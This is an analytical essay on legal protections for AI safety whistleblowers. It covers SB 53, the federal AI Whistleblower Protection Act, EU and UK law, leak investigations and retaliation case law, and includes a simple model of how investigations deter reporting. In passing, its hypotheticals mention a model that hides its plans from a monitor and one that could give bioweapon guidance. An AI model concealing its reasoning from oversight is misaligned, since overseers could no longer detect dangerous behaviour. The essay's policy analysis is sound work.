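Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. It would create the first federal protection written for AI workers, covering reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under this standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts haven't required anything close to a catastrophe to meet it. The bill would also bar contracts that force employees to take disputes over these protections to private arbitration.

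The bill has bipartisan sponsors, but Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed no action by June 2026 beyond referral to a Senate committee. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it might not protect evaluators hired by companies to test models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap would be a problem in California, where SB 53 is the law that an AI company in a safety dispute is most likely to have broken.

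A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises them for covering the whole industry and giving workers rights they can't sign away. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override state laws on frontier developers. A researcher might then gain a federal right but lose the protection of parts of SB 53. By contrast, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main frontier AI bills pending in early December, which are newer than the draft, would override stronger state laws.

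New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section. The original version had one that covered contractors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it earlier.

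New York's general whistleblower law already protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. In these respects, an AI researcher in New York may have better protection than one in San Francisco. Before going to a public body, the worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except when the danger is imminent or the worker fears that evidence will disappear.

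### European rules

The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders who report violations. It also protects colleagues who help them and relatives who could face retaliation at work. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true.

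The report must concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act makes this less of an obstacle than it is in America. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that ignores a dangerous test result may be breaking the duty to reduce risk, so a researcher can report the danger as a suspected violation.

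A worker can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, including the European Commission's AI Office. The directive also protects a worker who goes public if the authorities took no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The same protection applies if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

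Unusually, the directive also protects people accused in a report. Member states must respect the presumption of innocence and the accused person's rights to be heard and to see their file. This could help a researcher whom a colleague reports for misconduct, though national laws determine how the rights work in practice.

EU law may not help a researcher in California much. They could report an AI Act violation to EU authorities, but a California court deciding whether their dismissal was lawful would normally apply American law. A researcher employed in Paris or Dublin has a much clearer claim.

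The directive doesn't bind Britain, but British law protects a worker who reports a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it involves a crime. A worker qualifies for protection most easily by telling the employer, and must meet much stricter conditions when telling a journalist. British law matters for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

### One warning, four recipients

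Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer that plans to launch a new model in a week. Her tests suggest that the model could guide an untrained person through releasing a dangerous pathogen, and she writes a two-page memo with her results. She is a covered employee and has good reasons for her belief.

If she sends the memo to her manager, SB 53 protects her, because the manager has authority over her. If the launch would also break the company's published framework, section 1102.5 protects her as well. Saying so in the memo gives her a second claim if a court later decides that the danger was not catastrophic.

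SB 53 also protects a researcher who reports a danger to California's attorney general, and she doesn't have to tell her manager first. The law doesn't list other states' attorneys general among the protected recipients. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers reports to government agencies generally, but only if she is reporting a suspected violation.

If she sends it to METR without permission, none of these laws clearly protects her. METR is not a permitted recipient because it is neither a government body nor one of the company's employees. Its staff may still be better able than the attorney general's staff to judge whether her results are right. The company's permission would help her against an accusation of misconduct, but it would not make METR a permitted recipient.

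A researcher who reports a danger to a journalist has no clear protection, even if her manager and the attorney general have ignored her for months. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The First Amendment doesn't protect her from retaliation by a private employer.

There are reasonable grounds for treating these recipients differently. An official can keep trade secrets confidential, while a newspaper may publish information that helps competitors or, in this example, someone who wants to make a weapon. That argument is much weaker for an evaluator that has already agreed to keep the company's secrets. Evaluators were probably left off the list by oversight, since most whistleblower laws were written before they existed.

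In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Among other things, they asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. SB 53 now gives some of them an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, but not an independent organization.

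The omission matters more as outside evaluation grows. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch, who helps run AIWI and is therefore an advocate on this issue, contrasts that promise with the dismissals that followed within days. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. More researchers will have to talk to these auditors, and each company will decide what its researchers may say.

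Sending the memo to several people can also weaken her position. Suppose she tells her manager on Monday and METR on Tuesday, and the company fires her on Friday. The first report is protected, but the company can say it fired her for the second. She would do better to leave a few days between a protected report and any riskier step, and get written permission before contacting an evaluator such as METR.

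### Copying and keeping documents

Even when a report is protected, taking the supporting documents may still be unlawful. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't excuse unlawful access to material, and a company can often dismiss someone for breaking its rules on copying files, whatever their reason for doing so.

The most relevant decision for California is *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a defense contractor, of defrauding the government, and copied almost 11 gigabytes of its files before she left. The Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether public policy might excuse a whistleblower who took only what was reasonably necessary, but it held that such an exception could not cover "vast and indiscriminate" copying.

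Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, copied files that he believed showed wrongdoing and sent some to his mother for safekeeping. The bank sued him, but in 2017 a federal judge refused to reject his whistleblower defenses before trial, partly because he had given reasons for taking particular documents. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation.

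Copying confidential documents can also reduce what a researcher wins in court. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a secretary who feared for her job had copied confidential financial papers as "insurance", and the newspaper learned of this only after dismissing her. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she could still sue for age discrimination, but that the copying would generally rule out getting her job back and limit her back pay to the period before the newspaper found out.

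European law gives whistleblowers more protection. Under the EU whistleblower directive, they aren't liable for how they obtained the information they reported unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. Breaking a company policy on file transfers would not normally make them liable.

An American researcher is safest leaving files where they are and writing down, in their own words, what each one shows, its title, date and location, and who else has seen it. Notes kept at home should leave out trade secrets. A lawyer can then demand that the company preserve the files. If the company has already begun deleting them, that demand may be too late, and a lawyer might advise copying a few documents directly relevant to the report. A judge is much more likely to excuse this than copying an entire folder. Copying model weights or detailed instructions for a weapon would be very hard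 to justify, because those files are dangerous.

### What the companies promise

Company policies can protect more than the law does, for example by covering reports of a danger that breaks no law and falls below SB 53's threshold. But outsiders have had trouble getting access to these policies. The July 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, of the seven AI companies assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. That summer, AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, along with data such as how many reports they receive and how many reporters complain of retaliation. Such data would be more informative than the policies, since almost every large employer has a written rule against retaliation.

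The table compares what the companies have promised in their whistleblowing policies, codes of conduct and safety frameworks. SB 53 may have led some of them to adopt further internal rules.

| Company | Who handles a report | Can the reporter stay anonymous? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance for AI safety concerns; Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security for misconduct | Yes, through a hotline | None known |
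| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of its safety framework; board members if the report is about that officer | Yes | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Google's ethics and compliance staff | Yes, through a helpline | None known |
| Meta | Unclear for AI safety concerns | Yes, through a reporting line | None known |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

Anthropic's promises come from the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. The route to the board is valuable because the person who handles reports also makes many of the decisions that staff might want to report. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise is broader than SB 53 in one way, because it covers public criticism, but it does not stop the company from firing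 the critic.

xAI's 2025 risk framework took a different approach. It promised protection to employees who raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This leaves out a danger that is serious but some months away, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Google and Meta rely mainly on general codes of conduct that cover everything from bribery to harassment. These codes forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of misconduct, but it isn't obvious that a dangerous result from a well-run test counts as misconduct by anyone. Because Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, they must also give employees a confidential way to send accounting complaints to a committee of the board. Federal law doesn't require a similar channel for complaints about a dangerous model.

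None of the five companies is known to promise that an employee who reports a danger won't be investigated. A blanket promise would be a mistake, because an employee who expected to be caught leaking could protect themselves by filing a safety report first. But the same departments may handle both an employee's report and an investigation of that employee. At OpenAI, the security staff who ran a leak inquiry could also handle a researcher's complaint that the inquiry was retaliation.

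## When does an investigation itself break the law?

A company can lawfully investigate its staff, even just after one of them has reported a danger. But it may break the law if it orders witnesses not to talk to regulators, reveals or tries to find out who made a protected report, or uses the investigation to punish that person. American law is fairly clear about orders not to talk to regulators. It protects employees least against investigations used as punishment, because an employee usually can't sue until the investigation leads to a dismissal or some other concrete harm.

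### Ordering witnesses to stay silent

The main federal rule against silencing whistleblowers is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011 and is reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Settles With KBR On Effort To Impede Or Undermine Whistleblowers* (2015). It prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, and threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as such an action. The rule makes an exception for certain information connected with a lawyer's representation of a client, so it doesn't generally free an employee to disclose privileged conversations.

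KBR, the contractor that fought Harry Barko over its investigation files, was the first company to face charges over restrictive wording. In some internal investigations, KBR had witnesses sign a statement before their interviews saying they were "prohibited from discussing any particulars regarding this interview", or its subject matter, without permission from the company's law department. The full statement, quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2015), threatened discipline up to dismissal. Because some of these investigations concerned possible securities violations, the SEC (2015) found that the wording broke the rule. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the charges.

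The SEC found no apparent case in which KBR had stopped anyone from contacting the agency, but it objected that a blanket ban could discourage people from trying. KBR added a paragraph to tell employees that they could report possible violations of federal law to any government agency, including Congress, without "the prior authorization of the Law Department" and without telling the company. KBR also agreed to try to contact the US employees who had signed the old version.

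WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* criticized the order because the SEC had not shown that KBR meant to impede anyone. The phrase "action to impede" can reasonably be read to require that intent. But a rule that depended on intent would be hard to enforce, since almost any company could say it only wanted to protect its inquiry. KBR's form would also have deterred a nervous witness, whatever the company intended.

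The SEC has applied the rule to privately held companies, including the energy company Monolith Resources in 2023, so being private doesn't exempt an AI company. But the rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. If an interview form barred a researcher from telling California's attorney general about a dangerous model, she would have to rely on state law. SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting a rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making the reports it protects. Section 1102.5 similarly bars employers from preventing reports of suspected lawbreaking to the government. Neither law stops a company from telling a witness not to discuss the interview with METR or a journalist.

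OpenAI has faced a complaint under the SEC rule over its employment agreements, not its interviews. Anonymous whistleblowers made the complaint in June 2024, and their lawyer's letter to the SEC chair became public in July. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleged that the agreements barred employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any whistleblower reward. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

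The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty or settlement appears to have followed. The SEC doesn't normally announce that it has dropped a matter, so its silence isn't evidence that the agreements were lawful.

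Federal labor law also limits what a company can tell witnesses about talking to each other. Under *Stericycle*, a 2023 National Labor Relations Board decision, a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as discouraging staff from acting together over their working conditions. The employer can defend the rule by proving it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not. A request to keep interview questions confidential until the last interview is over would be much easier to defend than a permanent ban on discussing the investigation. It is less clear how the test applies to a one-off request to a single witness.

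*Stericycle* may be overturned. It was still in force in April, when *NLRB's Strict Decision on Work Rules Remains in Place* (Smith, 2026) described a reversal as likely but uncertain. On August 26, the board's top prosecutor said she was asking the board to overturn it in a case involving Honeywell, while her regional offices kept applying existing law (memo summarized by SHRM). In October, Law360's *Proposed NLRB Shift Could Allow More Secrecy In Probes* reported that the prosecutors wanted less scrutiny of confidentiality rules during open investigations. Employers say they need this change to investigate serious misconduct promptly, but union advocates worry that it will provide cover for threats against union supporters.

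### Exposing or hunting for the reporter

Anthony Menendez, an accounting director at the energy company Halliburton, believed the company was recording its revenue improperly. He complained confidentially to the SEC in November 2005 and to Halliburton's board three months later. The SEC told the company to preserve documents without saying who had complained, but the general counsel had seen the internal complaint and guessed. He sent a preservation notice saying the SEC had opened an inquiry into "the allegations of Mr. Menendez". Menendez's boss forwarded it to fifteen members of his group.

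Colleagues began to avoid Menendez. He went on leave and eventually resigned. In *Halliburton Company v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), the Fifth Circuit upheld a finding that naming him was retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The court stressed that his job depended on working with colleagues, and that his boss had earlier criticized him for not being a "team player". The award was $30,000 for emotional distress and damage to his reputation.

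Halliburton lost even though an administrative judge had found that it meant Menendez no harm and the SEC recommended no action over the accounting. The case took more than eight years, and Menendez was awarded $30,000. Halliburton could have avoided the case with a notice that identified the documents by subject and left out his name. At an AI company, where few people may have worked on a given test, even such a notice could reveal who made the report.

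A company can also break the law by trying to find out who made a report. In April 2015, the SEC asked HomeStreet, a financial company in Seattle, for documents about its accounting. HomeStreet assumed that someone had complained and tried to identify the "whistleblower", according to the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017).

HomeStreet's main suspect was a former executive whose legal costs it had agreed to cover. He had already denied being the whistleblower, but Governance Intelligence's *SEC has been actively enforcing whistleblower protection rules* reports that the company repeatedly asked him to reaffirm this before it would pay. The company also suggested that it might be able to refuse payment. His lawyer declined to answer and at one point cited Rule 21F-17, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Settles Another Action Involving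 Whistleblowers*. HomeStreet eventually paid the legal costs.

The SEC fined HomeStreet $500,000 for its hunt for the whistleblower, for improper accounting, and for severance agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. It is impossible to tell how much of the fine was for the hunt. As with KBR, the SEC knew of nobody HomeStreet had silenced.

The best-known case of a hunt for a whistleblower involved the British bank Barclays and its chief executive, Jes Staley. In June 2016 a board member received an anonymous letter from "John Q. Public", supposedly a shareholder, about an executive Barclays had hired and Staley's part in the matter. A second letter, apparently from employees, arrived days later. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), published by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial conduct regulator, sets out what happened next:

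- On June 28, Staley told the bank's security team to find the author of the first letter.
- On June 29, colleagues advised him not to, because the compliance department might be treating the letter as a whistleblower's report. He accepted the advice, and the search stopped.
- On July 8, compliance told him that the allegations about hiring seemed unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as a whistleblower's report, didn't check, and told security to start again.

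The security team never identified the author. The FCA and another regulator together fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity. Their main criticism was that he should have left the matter to compliance, because the letter was partly about him and he therefore had a conflict of interest. Barclays had to report to the regulators each year on how it handled whistleblowers. New York's financial regulator later fined the bank $15 million, and Barclays cut Staley's bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

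Staley's mistake would be easy to repeat at an AI company, where an executive who is the subject of a complaint may also be able to give orders to the security team. British regulators could punish Staley personally because he ran a regulated bank, but no American regulator has similar powers over the chief executive of an AI lab.

A search for a journalist's source is different, because American law generally doesn't protect a researcher who goes to the press. But that search can also identify someone who reported to the government, if the same person sent a memo to a newspaper and to the attorney general. A company could reduce this risk by asking only about contacts with journalists or other named outsiders. After HomeStreet, asking an employee "Have you spoken to any government agency?" would be hard to justify in a leak investigation.

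### Can opening an inquiry be a punishment?

Most American retaliation laws require an "adverse action", meaning treatment harmful enough to support a legal claim. The usual federal test comes from *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), in which a railroad suspended Sheila White without pay for 37 days after she complained of discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the employer's action might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. It held that the suspension did meet this test, even though the railroad later gave her back pay. The Fifth Circuit applied the same test in Menendez's case.

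Federal courts have often held that opening an investigation isn't an adverse action by itself, although an investigation by corporate security would probably dissuade many people from making a report. The courts reason that an inquiry only gathers facts and may clear the employee. Employers also have to look into complaints against whistleblowers, and might hesitate if every inquiry could lead to a lawsuit.

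In *Sistek v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2020), a manager at the department said it had investigated him in retaliation for reporting concerns about financial practices. The Federal Circuit held that even a retaliatory investigation is not in itself a "personnel action" under the law that protects federal whistleblowers. If a personnel action such as a demotion follows, the employee can use the investigation as evidence and recover some of the costs it caused.

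This makes sense for an inquiry that consists of one interview and ends within a week, but less sense for one like Google's investigation of Margaret Mitchell, who lost access to her work for about a month. In that time a researcher might miss a model launch she had warned about. Courts recognize some exceptions. The Second Circuit held in *Cox v. Onondaga County Sheriff's Department* (2014) that an investigation can be retaliatory if the employer conducts it in a way that would deter a reasonable worker from complaining. American nuclear regulators have also considered the question, in a case against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company.

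SB 53 forbids retaliation but doesn't define it, so a California court would probably look to earlier state cases. The most useful is *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005). Elysa Yanowitz, a sales manager, refused to dismiss a saleswoman whom an executive found unattractive. Her superiors then asked her subordinates for negative information about her and criticized her in front of them. The California Supreme Court held that retaliation must materially affect someone's job, but that a court should consider a series of an employer's actions together. A researcher could argue that a phone search, a suspension and the loss of a project together amounted to retaliation, even if none did separately.

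British law is more generous here. It protects workers from any "detriment" on account of a protected disclosure, which can include an unjustified investigation.

### Who has to prove what

Researchers can rarely find written proof that they were fired for reporting their company, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove the reason for the dismissal. In many American employment cases, the employer only has to state a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that it is a *pretext*, or false excuse. Typical evidence includes an explanation that keeps changing or a punishment that is inconsistent with company policy.

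Whistleblower laws often use a test that is easier for the employee to meet. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If a jury thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher regardless, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard but lose under this one.

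SB 53 sets the same two burdens, which also apply to claims under California's section 1102.5. The California Supreme Court confirmed this for section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), brought by a paint company manager who said he had lost his job for reporting an order to mistint slow-selling paint. Employees in these cases don't have to prove that the company's reason was false, because a dismissal can have a genuine reason and still be unlawful if the report also contributed to it.

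**Murray v. UBS.** In the leading case on this test, Trevor Murray, a researcher at UBS, wrote reports on mortgage-backed securities and had to certify that they reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business line wanted and later recommended removing him, despite his recent strong review. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after his second complaint, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

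The Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required proof of "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. An employee has to show that the employer treated him worse because of his report, but not that the employer was hostile. In response to UBS's warning that innocent employers would lose such cases, the Court said they could still win by showing they would have done the same to an "otherwise identical employee" who had reported nothing.

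Murray then lost the verdict again on a different point. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of the three judges on the Second Circuit panel held that this was too broad, and that a whistleblower's report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower. The report has affected how the company decided, but hasn't necessarily made dismissal more likely.

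On November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The Second Circuit had sent the case back to the trial court, so a new trial was still possible. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that Murray "ultimately lost".

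The Second Circuit's own opinion lists decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that use the broader definition, including the Ninth Circuit's *Frost v. BNSF* (2019). In *Frost*, a railroad dismissed a worker for breaking safety rules after he had reported an injury. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that the railroad wasn't liable if it honestly believed he had broken the rules. A California court interpreting SB 53 could follow either definition, though *Frost* seems the more natural starting point.

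European law puts more of the burden of proof on employers. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, if an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves that it had proper grounds.

### When the inquiry finds a real but minor breach

Suppose a safety researcher in California tells the attorney general that her company launched a model without a test its safety framework required. A week later the attorney general asks the company for records. Executives guess who reported it, and security staff search her work account. They find that in January she emailed slides to her personal address to practice a talk at home. The slides contained nothing secret, but company policy forbids sending any work file to a personal account, and the company dismisses her.

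She would argue that her report led to the search, which found the email that led to her dismissal, and that nobody would have looked otherwise. The timing also helps her, because since 2024 California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected activities. These apparently include reports under section 1102.5, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

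The company would answer that it dismissed her for the email. It may have learned of the breach from her report, but that doesn't make the report a reason for the dismissal.

Railroad cases support both arguments, under a law with the same two burdens. In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016), a worker reported an injury, and the railroad investigated, found that he had taken used railroad ties home, and fired him. He said he had permission. The Seventh Circuit overturned a jury verdict in his favor, reasoning that an injury report that merely sets off the events leading to a dismissal is not its legal cause. But in *DeFrancesco v. Union Railroad*, a worker reported slipping on ice, and the railroad reviewed a video and his disciplinary record before suspending him for 15 days. The Labor Department's review board ruled for him. It asked whether the railroad looked for rule violations when nobody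 had reported an injury, and whether it punished uninjured workers who broke the same rules.

The board's approach seems to fit this example better. The company has to show what it would have done if the researcher had reported nothing, and in that case it might never have opened her email. *Koziara* would be more persuasive if the company had an ordinary way of finding the breach, such as a monthly scan of everyone's outgoing mail.

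How the company had treated other employees would probably decide the case. Suppose that in the previous year it had caught 12 people sending harmless files to themselves, sent 11 of them a reminder and dismissed one, who had sent model code. It would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. If it had dismissed all 12, its position would be much stronger.

Even if a company dismisses everyone it catches breaking a rule, it still treats people who complain worse if it searches only their accounts. A fair comparison has to cover whom the company searched as well as what it did with the results. It also has to allow for real differences between employees, such as an earlier warning or a lie told to investigators. The company holds nearly all of this information, and the researcher may need a lawsuit to get it.

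Employers need a defense in cases like this because a protected report doesn't excuse unrelated misconduct. If the researcher had sent herself model weights, the company could reasonably have dismissed her at once, and her report to the attorney general shouldn't have saved her job. She also couldn't escape responsibility for skipping a test herself by reporting that it was skipped. On a related issue, a September labor board decision gives employers more freedom to discipline abusive or threatening conduct linked to protected activity, according to WisBusiness' *NLRB decision gives employers more leeway on disciplining worker misconduct* (2026).

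A company is in a much better position if it was already investigating before the researcher's report. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with a step it was already considering. A dated record of when and why the investigation began can therefore protect an honest employer.

A company's defense is also stronger if the person who decided on the punishment didn't know about the report, but the company can't rely on this if someone with a grudge heavily influenced the case. In *Poland v. Chertoff* (2007), a customs agent had complained of age discrimination, and a manager he had accused requested an inquiry into him. Other officials then transferred him across the country. The Ninth Circuit held the agency responsible because the manager had heavily influenced a supposedly independent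 process.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni would first have to identify a protected report that OpenAI knew about before any of these burdens helped them. Korbak's work on the drop in monitorability might qualify if he had told someone with authority over him that the drop created a catastrophic danger or broke the law. His conversations with METR probably would not qualify, no matter how soon before his dismissal they took place.

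## Do investigations deter or distort safety reporting?

Investigations probably do both, though nobody has published a study measuring either effect at an AI company. An investigation deters reporting if researchers report fewer dangers because of it. It distorts reporting if they still raise dangers, but later, more vaguely, only in conversation, or with someone who can't fix the problem. Distortion is harder to detect because a company that only counts its reports might see the same number as before.

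Suppose a researcher finds in March that a model sometimes hides its plans from a monitor. If she tells nobody, that is deterrence. It is distortion if she mentions it to a colleague over lunch, writes "some oversight concerns" instead of giving the failure rate, or waits until June to be surer, by which time the company may have launched the model.

### How warnings get lost or changed

Fear of being identified is the most obvious reason to stay silent about a safety problem. A leak investigation adds to this fear because investigators start with the people who opened the relevant files. A researcher checking whether a safety problem is real may open dozens of documents outside her project, which looks suspicious in an access log. If she starts opening fewer documents to avoid suspicion, she may never find the problem, even though she never decided to keep quiet.

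Researchers may also be unsure whom they can talk to. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees might worry that sharing information with outside reviewers would breach their confidentiality agreements. The reviewers may not notice what they are missing. If an engineer answers the most important question with "I'd have to check" and never follows up, a reviewer may conclude that a safeguard works better than it does.

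People who expect the company to search their messages tend to write less down. Some move to phone calls or disappearing messages, and others stop discussing their worries with colleagues. This protects them from an investigator who misreads a careless joke. But after an incident, the company lacks a record of who knew about the danger and when. A researcher also loses her best evidence that she raised the danger before the company punished her.

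A cautious researcher might send a finding to the company's lawyers before telling anyone else. That is sensible if she thinks she may have broken a rule, but the lawyers may take weeks or suggest softer wording. Meanwhile, engineers who could fix the problem may not hear about it. Former Meta researchers say legal review weakened their child-safety research, which Meta denies.

Interviews can also change what people say. An investigator who asks "Who sent these slides to METR?" will mostly get answers about the sending. A witness is unlikely to volunteer that the slides described a failed test, especially if that would suggest a motive for leaking them. In a technical inquiry, an engineer who dismissed an alert has a reason to describe it as more ambiguous than it seemed at the time. The written findings can leave out the safety problem even if neither person lies.

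Most of a dismissed researcher's colleagues never meet an investigator, so they try to work out what to avoid from the departure and the company's short explanation. If they can't tell which conduct led to the dismissal, they may avoid everything the researcher was known for, including work that was part of the researcher's job.

### A simple model of the decision

A researcher who weighs only her own costs and benefits will report a danger when

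B > p × C

Here B is the expected benefit of reporting, which is the chance that the report changes something multiplied by how much she cares about the change. The chance that reporting leads to an investigation of her is p, and C is how much an investigation would harm her.

People who report wrongdoing can lose more than their salary. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) examines career, financial and social consequences for up to 1,168 people who filed lawsuits accusing companies of defrauding the US government. An AI researcher might also lose unvested stock, a work visa tied to the job, and access to the unreleased models she studies.

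These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose an investigation has a 25% chance of ending in dismissal, which she counts as a loss of 340 points, and a 75% chance of clearing her, which still means a loss of 20 points from stress and lost work. C is then 0.25 × 340 + 0.75 × 20, or 100 points. If p is 5%, the expected loss from reporting is 5 points.

She has three findings. Reporting a faint anomaly is worth 6 points, a worrying pattern 12, and a clear failure 30. At an expected loss of 5 points, she reports all three. If p rises to 15%, the expected loss is 15 points and she reports only the clear failure. The company still learns of its worst problem but misses the two earlier warnings, which might have been easier to act on.

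Now suppose the company has 100 safety researchers, ten of whom often talk to outside evaluators, and it dismisses one of their colleagues.

- If it shows convincingly that he sold designs to a competitor, the others have little reason to change their estimate, and p stays at 5%.
- If it says he talked to evaluators without approval, the ten who do similar work might raise their estimate to 25% until they get approval. The other 90 stay at 5%.
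- If it gives no reason, each of the 100 might think it equally likely that he did something they would never do, which would leave p at 5%, or something they do every week, which would raise it to 25%. Their estimate becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25%, or 15%.

In the last case all 100 researchers keep both the faint anomaly and the worrying pattern to themselves, compared with only ten in the second case. The company's real intentions don't affect these numbers, so a justified dismissal can silence as many people as retaliation if colleagues can't tell them apart.

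The same arithmetic can lead her to distort a concern when she can choose how to raise it. In this table, weaker warnings do less good but also carry less risk, and the dismissal triples the perceived risk of each. C is still 100 points.

| How she raises the worrying pattern | Net benefit before the dismissal | Net benefit after it |
|---|---|---|
| Full written report | 12 − 5 = 7 | 12 − 15 = −3 |
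| Vague written report | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 9 = −2 |
| Spoken remark to her manager | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

After the dismissal, her best choice changes from the full report to the remark, which her manager may forget and which she would struggle to prove in court.

The model leaves out some things that make people speak up anyway. A strong sense of duty can make B very large, and a company may later discipline someone who knew about a danger and told nobody. But most of the benefit of a good warning goes to other people while the researcher bears the burden, so she may stay silent even when a report would clearly do more good than harm overall.

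### Evidence from other workplaces

The best studies look at what happens when losing a job becomes more or less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income a worker loses if fired in retaliation. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This fits the model well, because a lower C should matter most where p is high.

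Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a change in the other direction. In 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. Among sexual harassment charges that workers there filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the share that had merit (including those the employer settled) then rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to comparison states. Dahl and Knepper conclude that victims had begun reporting only the more severe or clear-cut cases.

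This holds only if the cut didn't change how badly employers behaved, which is plausible but hard to verify. If that's true, the result is more worrying for AI safety than for harassment law, because the first sign that a model is dangerous is often a strange result that might mean nothing, and a nervous researcher would drop that sort of report first.

Both studies looked at changes in the financial cost of losing a job, not in the chance of an investigation. They also mostly concern people who depend on unemployment benefits far more than a well-paid AI researcher does. A researcher with several job offers might hardly worry about losing her job, but one whose visa depends on her employer might worry a great deal.

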